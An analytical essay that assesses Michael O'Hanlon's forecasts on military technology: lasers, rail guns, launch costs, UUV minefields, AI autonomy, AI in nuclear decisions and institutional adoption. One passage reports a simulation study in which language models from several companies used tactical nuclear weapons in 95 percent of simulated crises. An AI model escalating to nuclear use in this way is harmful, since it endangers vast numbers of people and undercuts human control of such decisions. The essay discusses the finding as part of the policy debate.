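By May 2026 laser weapons worked, but the US Navy had hardly adopted them. HELIOS, a 60-kilowatt laser on the destroyer USS Preble, was the only laser capable of downing drones on an active Navy warship, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Containerized Variant Of Navy's Drone-Swatting HELIOS Laser Being Pushed By Congress*. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, disclosed in January 2026 that the laser had stopped four drones in a demonstration at sea. Three months later the Pentagon released its next budget request, which Laser Wars' *Last Ride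 of the HELIOS* interpreted as a sign that the system was making no progress. Members of Congress have pushed for a version in a shipping container. The Navy has already tried another containerized laser aboard the carrier George H.W. Bush, using power from the ship's reactors, according to Laser Wars' *The Navy's Long Cruise to a Laser Fleet*.

Funding has also been inconsistent. Congress provided $1.1 billion for unclassified directed-energy work in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon requested about $790 million for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists no known "program of record" (an established program with its own funding plan). O'Hanlon expected a prototype of a fighter-mounted laser by 2021, but the Air Force ended the project without testing the laser on a fighter in flight.

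Israel has gone further, announcing in 2025 that its lasers had shot down enemy drones during the war with Hezbollah. Its armed forces received the first operational Iron Beam system that December. O'Hanlon was about right on what lasers could do but too optimistic about how soon American forces would use them. The Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, now argues that power is available and that the difficulty is designing ships around the weapon. He has had lasers included in the design of a proposed new battleship, according to Janes.

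O'Hanlon saw less promise in high-powered microwaves, which damage electronics. A target twice as far away receives only a quarter of the energy, and the attacker may not know whether the shot worked. These problems matter less against small drones, which come close and visibly fall when disabled. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus used a microwave weapon to disable 49 drones at once. O'Hanlon's argument for swarms allowed for this kind of area defense, although combat is harder than a demonstration.

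### Rail guns

A rail gun fires a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. O'Hanlon thought rail guns might soon replace conventional guns on some large ships, with ranges of 100 miles or more and at least twice the projectile speed. He cited the 2018 edition of a Congressional Research Service report whose later editions record how the program stalled. In the 2020 edition, *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile*, the rail gun was still one of three new ship weapons in development. By the 2021 edition, the Navy had proposed suspending work on it, citing limited money, the difficulty of fitting the gun to ships and progress in other weapons. The Congressional Research Service's successor report, *Navy Shipboard Lasers*, no longer covered the rail gun.

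In his 2023 interview with Welch and Schneider, O'Hanlon discussed a more exotic version, an intercontinental rail gun. He said its projectile would be hard to guide and that a slower one able to home in on its target had proved more useful. The difficulty of guidance cannot fully explain what happened to the Navy's gun, because the Navy proposed suspending its guided projectile in the same budget.

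Work on rail guns has continued elsewhere, and Japan fired one from a ship at a target vessel in 2025. The battleship that the Trump administration proposed that December would carry a rail gun, but that weapon is a long way from entering service. O'Hanlon was clearly too optimistic when he wrote "soon", but his forecast for 2040 could still come true.

### Rockets and satellites

O'Hanlon was skeptical about cheap access to space because earlier promises had failed. He wrote that the cost of putting a pound into orbit had stayed about the same since the Apollo program. Reusable rockets might eventually cut costs by half or more, and SpaceX claimed that its Falcon Heavy would be over 75 percent cheaper than the Delta IV. But he considered a 25 percent cut a more realistic goal for the foreseeable future. He also listed reusable rockets among the technologies that might advance very fast,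 which seems inconsistent with that figure.

SpaceX's claim was roughly correct at advertised prices. In 2018 a fully expendable Falcon Heavy cost about $150 million and could lift 64 metric tons to low orbit. The largest Delta IV cost about $350 million and could lift 29 metric tons, so Falcon Heavy's price per ton was about 80 percent lower. SpaceX has since made reuse routine, launching more than 160 rockets in 2025 and flying some boosters more than 30 times.

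SpaceX has not passed all its savings on to customers. The advertised price of its smaller Falcon 9 rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2025, though after inflation it fell by only about 12 percent. A SpaceX official said in 2020 that a launch cost the company about $28 million. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded SpaceX 28 missions for $5.9 billion and its rival United Launch Alliance 19 for $5.4 billion. SpaceX's average price per mission was 25 percent lower, although the missions differ. Prices have fallen further than O'Hanlon forecast, compared with the rockets he took as his baseline, but most of the fall came before he published his forecast.

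Cheap launches made O'Hanlon's forecast for satellites come true on a larger scale than he described. His example was Planet, whose nearly 200 satellites, about five kilograms each, photographed the whole Earth every day. By October 2025, SpaceX had launched more than 10,000 satellites for Starlink alone. In September 2025, the Pentagon began launching its own network of small satellites for communications and missile tracking. O'Hanlon doubted that a ban on anti-satellite weapons could protect such networks, since any maneuverable satellite could carry explosives to another.

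### Materials, soldiers and 3D printing

O'Hanlon expected nanomaterials, whose structures measure billionths of a meter, to improve explosives, body armor and batteries by as much as 50 to 100 percent, which matches his definition of "high" progress. But he said the cost must not be prohibitive and gave no price, which makes this forecast hard to check. He did not expect materials designed atom by atom to become major parts of weapons before 2040.

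O'Hanlon foresaw drugs and powered suits that would let soldiers run one or two miles per hour faster, stay awake a day longer or lift 50 percent more. He doubted that these gains would matter much if both sides had them.

O'Hanlon thought 3D printing might cut the supplies a deployed force needs by 10 to 20 percent, not 50 to 75 percent. Printers can make some spare parts, but most of what an army hauls is fuel, food and water. That reasoning still holds, but it considers only the weight that printing saves. In Ukraine, workshops and volunteers print drone parts and casings for small bombs. These items weigh little, but they help supply the weapons that now do much of the damage.

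## What O'Hanlon thinks the changes mean for war, and his other writing on AI

O'Hanlon thinks a few fast-moving technologies could transform war even if most sensors, vehicles and ships change slowly. In 2018 he wrote that the revolution in military affairs, which he had doubted in the 1990s, "may be back". He hedged this, writing, "The sum total may or may not add up to a revolution."

O'Hanlon rates each technology separately, so his case for a change in warfare needs two more steps. The fast-advancing technologies have to reinforce one another, as small computers and sensors did in drones, and armed forces and political leaders then have to find new ways of fighting with them. He thinks rivalry with China and Russia makes such a change more likely, because both countries can now afford to compete with the West in military innovation. The rivalry also makes falling behind more dangerous.

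O'Hanlon judged that computer hardware, software and robotics all advanced at a revolutionary pace between 2000 and 2020, yet he concluded that no broad military revolution followed. Top ratings for a few technologies are therefore not enough, and much depends on the later steps. He expects 2020–2040 to be different because AI will join the fast-advancing fields, armed forces may make fuller use of the technology they have, and great powers are competing again. These reasons are plausible, but he gives no probability for a revolution, and his wording, "may or may not", would fit almost any outcome by 2040.

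### Later versions of the verdict

O'Hanlon has changed his estimate of the odds very little since then. In June 2020 he repeated his overall assessment in an abridged version for a NATO air power center. A year later, in Defense News, he still saw a greater chance of a true revolution than in the previous 20 years, though probably not one on the scale of World War II's.

He also explained that mistakenly believing a military revolution is under way can do harm. Such a belief helped persuade Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to try to cut American ground forces, and then to invade Iraq in 2003 with a small army. The Pentagon was already funding nearly all the technologies in the forecast, so O'Hanlon advised skepticism toward most calls for urgent transformation.

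In his January 2022 policy brief, O'Hanlon put protection ahead of new weapons. He argued that the United States did not always have to be first with an offensive technology but could not leave itself open to a disabling first blow. This priority fits the biggest omission in his first forecast, the vulnerability of computers. He went further in his 2023 interview with Welch and Schneider, where he doubted that a lack of firepower would lead anyone to attack the United States. He worried about attacks on command networks and on the ports, railroads and airfields that American forces need in order to deploy.

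### A minefield off Riga

In his 2018 Brookings essay on AI, which drew on his forthcoming book *The Senkaku Paradox*, O'Hanlon described one way to delay American forces. In his scenario, set sometime before 2040, Russian troops without insignia seize a farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia, and NATO has to decide whether to send a large force to retake it. Russia could release hundreds of unmanned underwater vehicles, in effect miniature submarines carrying explosives, from its territory of Kaliningrad. They would travel to waters off the Baltic ports and act as mobile mines. Mines have caused most of the US Navy's ship losses since World War II, and the Navy has mainly coped by avoiding waters that might contain them.

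To estimate how many UUVs Russia would need, O'Hanlon imagines a line of them across the approach to Riga, where the water is about 40 miles wide. He assumes each could strike about as far as an American Mark 48 torpedo, which typically locks on to targets from 4,000 yards, or about 2.3 miles. One UUV would then cover a strip about 4.5 miles wide, and nine would cover the whole approach. O'Hanlon prefers to space them a mile apart, which would take 40 UUVs and put any ship crossing the line within reach of four or five.

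He suggests multiplying by two, three or four to allow for devices that malfunction or that NATO destroys. With several lines, he arrives at 200 to 500 devices, for no more than several hundred million dollars. He doesn't give the number of lines, but three would produce about the right total:

devices = (40 ÷ spacing in miles) × number of lines × allowance for losses

| Spacing | One line, no losses | Three lines, half lost (×2) | Three lines, three-quarters lost (×4) | Three lines, 90 percent lost (×10) |
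|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 8 | 48 | 96 | 240 |
| 2 miles | 20 | 120 | 240 | 600 |
| 1 mile | 40 | 240 | 480 | 1,200 |

Three lines would need between 48 and 1,200 devices, depending on two numbers that nobody knows. O'Hanlon's one-mile spacing is cautious, since a line could lose three of every four devices and still have no gaps if the losses were evenly spread. His price is less cautious. Several hundred million dollars for 500 devices is roughly $1 million each, while a Mark 48 torpedo costs several million. At $5 million each, 500 devices would cost $2.5 billion, which Russia could still afford.

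The calculation also assumes that the devices would work. O'Hanlon cites a 2013 RAND study that rated such networks between 1 and 3 on a nine-point scale of technological maturity. NATO could try to destroy the UUVs before Russia released them, or hunt them with its own robots. It could also land its forces in France, the Netherlands or Germany and move them east by road and rail, though this would cause considerable delay. O'Hanlon still expects NATO to be favored in a conventional war. He is more worried that Russia might doubt NATO's willingness to come at all, or might use nuclear weapons if it were losing.

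AI has a smaller role in this scenario than the essay's title, *The role of AI in future warfare*, suggests. UUVs that communicate could detect a gap in the line and move to fill it, and O'Hanlon expects better AI to make such a network largely autonomous. But if NATO jammed their communications, extra devices that moved now and then would do much the same job, and they would need navigation and a timer but no machine learning.

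### AI, autonomy and three proposed limits

In *The evolution of artificial intelligence and future of national security*, an article written in about 2020 for The National Interest, O'Hanlon and Lori Robinson, a retired Air Force general, complained that people often confuse AI with autonomy. A machine is autonomous if it acts without a human in the loop. It uses AI only if it has derived its own rules from data. A cruise missile is autonomous but does not use AI, because it follows a script that people wrote in advance. Project Maven's image software, by contrast, used AI but did not fire at anything.

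Lethal autonomy is older than the debate about AI weapons. The United States has had cruise missiles since the 1970s. By the 1990s engineers knew how to build "skeet" submunitions, small weapons that search a battlefield for warm objects such as tanks and decide when to attack. A rule that covered only AI would miss these weapons. Robinson and O'Hanlon therefore included "other complex algorithms" when they proposed restricting where and when machines may use lethal force. Such a rule might allow a swarm to attack only near a ship or a military airfield, or over the Korean demilitarized zone.

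They also suggested banning machines from deciding when to kill people. Their example was a robot that uses facial recognition to hunt a terrorist leader through a large city, where a mistake or a hacker could cause a disaster. Finally, they wanted to ban AI attacks on the nuclear command systems of major powers. A government that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them while it still could.

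The ban on machines that kill people is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Robinson and O'Hanlon expected armed forces to give robots more authority to use force, and they thought Russia would probably oppose restrictions, which would be hard to verify anyway. Because a robot that attacks a tank also kills the crew, the ban makes more sense if it applies only to machines that pick out individual people, but they did not define it that way.

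### Which claims AI has overtaken

Robinson and O'Hanlon wanted to calm the excitement about AI, and wrote that many of the systems people imagined would take decades to develop. They described machine learning as producing "artificial instincts more than intelligence" and did not expect deep thought from it in the foreseeable future.

Both claims are now out of date for work that consists of handling information. Models can now reason through difficult problems in mathematics and programming, and the Pentagon has used them in war. According to an official cited in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), image recognition in the Maven Smart System raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI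 Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to synthesize intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages during the 2026 war on Iran.

Their caution has held up better for robots that fight on their own. Small drones cannot carry the computers and batteries that the best models need. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports that object-recognition software performs about 30 percent worse on hardware that small than in the laboratory. Smoke, dust and decoys add to the difficulty. He found that all the unmanned systems in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew.

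He also points out that American weapons have recognized targets and steered themselves through the final approach for decades, since before modern AI. He thinks the biggest change is in scale and cost. One Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. This supports Robinson and O'Hanlon's argument that AI is one part of a longer computer revolution.

### AI and nuclear war

O'Hanlon's newest book, *To Dare Mighty Things* (2026), is about American defense strategy since the Revolution, according to his Brookings biography. He wrote more directly about AI in *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a 2025 Brookings commentary. In it he defended the agreement Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that AI should never decide to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had done preparatory work for the agreement in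 five years of unofficial talks.

He bases his case on three Cold War crises. In 1962 nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and a quiet deal. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. That November the Soviet Union armed nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to do the same.

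O'Hanlon argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen escalation in each case. He concludes from the Cuban crisis that the ban should also cover decisions to attack nuclear weapons with conventional ones.

These cases show why the decision is dangerous, but they cannot show that AI would have decided worse than people did. O'Hanlon picked crises in which someone showed restraint, and in 1962 the advisers who wanted to bomb were human. A capable model could also have made Petrov's inference about the size of the attack. O'Hanlon grants that AI might sometimes be more restrained than people.

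Simulations provide some support for his worry. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the defense analyst John Arquilla describes an experiment in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The result may not carry over to a real crisis, since nobody dies in a simulation, but it is a good reason to keep people in charge.

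A skeptic could reply that people will be in charge anyway. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites an American law that calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and argues that political decisions will always determine whether anyone uses nuclear weapons.

The Biden–Xi agreement covers only part of what Robinson and O'Hanlon proposed. The retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center describes it as applying to authorizing and executing launches (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A country could keep that promise and still use AI to attack another country's nuclear command system.

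### Do organizations decide the outcome?

O'Hanlon thinks the behavior of armed forces is harder to predict than technology. In his interview with Welch and Schneider, he recalled that the Air Force had drones in the 1990s but preferred to leave bombing to pilots. The CIA armed them because it had specific jobs to do after the September 11 attacks and no money for a fleet of stealth aircraft. The Air Force then followed because it could not accept being second-best at attacking from the air. O'Hanlon concludes that some rivalry between agencies is healthy, and he wants civilian leaders to support dissenters without assuming they are right.

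The strongest recent evidence for O'Hanlon's view comes from Steckler, who sorted the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. Two of them, technical problems and industrial capacity, mainly concern whether anyone can build the machines. The other six are culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of operations.

One of his cases is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental task force tried this and, by its commander's account, raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone that took off slowly and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions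 of dollars. Steckler served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the idea.

He also explains why the Pentagon's Replicator program fell far short of its target. It had no budget line of its own and depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Units received no new doctrine for using them.

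War can remove many of these obstacles. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an unmanned system but can now do so in as little as two weeks. But Steckler doubts that even a total war would quickly solve the remaining technical problems or replace the Chinese parts that drone makers rely on. O'Hanlon's emphasis on organizations fits much of the American record, but small autonomous drones also need better technology.

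The air war against Iran tests his claim in a different way, because American forces adopted AI quickly and used it heavily. They struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success or changing how Americans fight. Arquilla blames the strategy, arguing that from Korea to Afghanistan, bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, and that AI only helped the Air Force bomb faster.

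This agrees with O'Hanlon's view that technology needs new ideas about how to fight, and it shows that quick adoption is not enough. However, the war is weak evidence about AI on its own, because the United States also used naval forces, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) warns against crediting or blaming airpower alone for the result.

Some of Arquilla's details should also be read with caution. He estimates that American and Israeli forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which left just under three minutes to consider each one. The three-minute figure assumes that a single team reviewed the targets in sequence, but several teams could have worked at once. He also attributes the bombing of an Iranian school on the first day, which killed more than 100 children, to outdated information in the AI targeting system, but the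 military was still investigating that strike when Steckler published his study in August 2026.

### Whether he understates the change

Some writers expect a much bigger change than O'Hanlon does. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2019), Christian Brose argued that a force built around small numbers of large, expensive, crewed systems would not survive against swarms of intelligent machines. He wanted the United States to build large numbers of cheap, expendable and highly autonomous systems instead. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2026) describes drones and AI as the technologies now transforming warfare. It warns that rivals will eclipse the American military if the Pentagon fails to adapt, because the United States will not lead in these fields as it once did in stealth and guided weapons.

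Arquilla shares this view of drones, though he has criticized the bombing of Iran. He reports that Ukrainian operators now often oversee several drones each and leave the final attack to AI. He considers this the beginning of a transformation in military affairs.

O'Hanlon has not answered these writers point by point, but he has given reasons for resisting their conclusion. He told Welch and Schneider that a country that dismantles its existing forces gives up real capability, so it should be sure the replacements will work. He came closer to a reply in an August 2026 podcast, which the defense analyst Robbin Laird (2026) summarized in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. O'Hanlon said that the war in Ukraine had "revolutionized the close fight", with mass-produced drones replacing artillery and making it almost impossible to move unseen. But he attributed this to a front that has barely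 moved for years, which lets both armies cover it densely with drones.

He therefore expects the lessons to apply best in Korea, where both sides have fortified a fixed line for decades. A war in the Baltic states would probably involve more movement and heavy jamming by both sides. Outside the close fight, he favors gradual change and supports continued upgrades to the Abrams tank. But he doesn't want the Army to ignore drones. According to Laird, he was troubled when its acting chief decided to turn a new drone battalion into an airborne infantry unit, and he suspected that new leaders sometimes undo a project because it belonged to their predecessors.

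O'Hanlon's argument about Ukraine depends on the static front having made drones so effective, rather than the reverse. The timing supports him, because the front had largely settled by the end of 2022, before either army was using small attack drones in very large numbers. But drones have since made it much harder to break through, so they help preserve the conditions he credits for their success. A fast-moving offensive against an army that already had millions of drones would be a better test of his argument.
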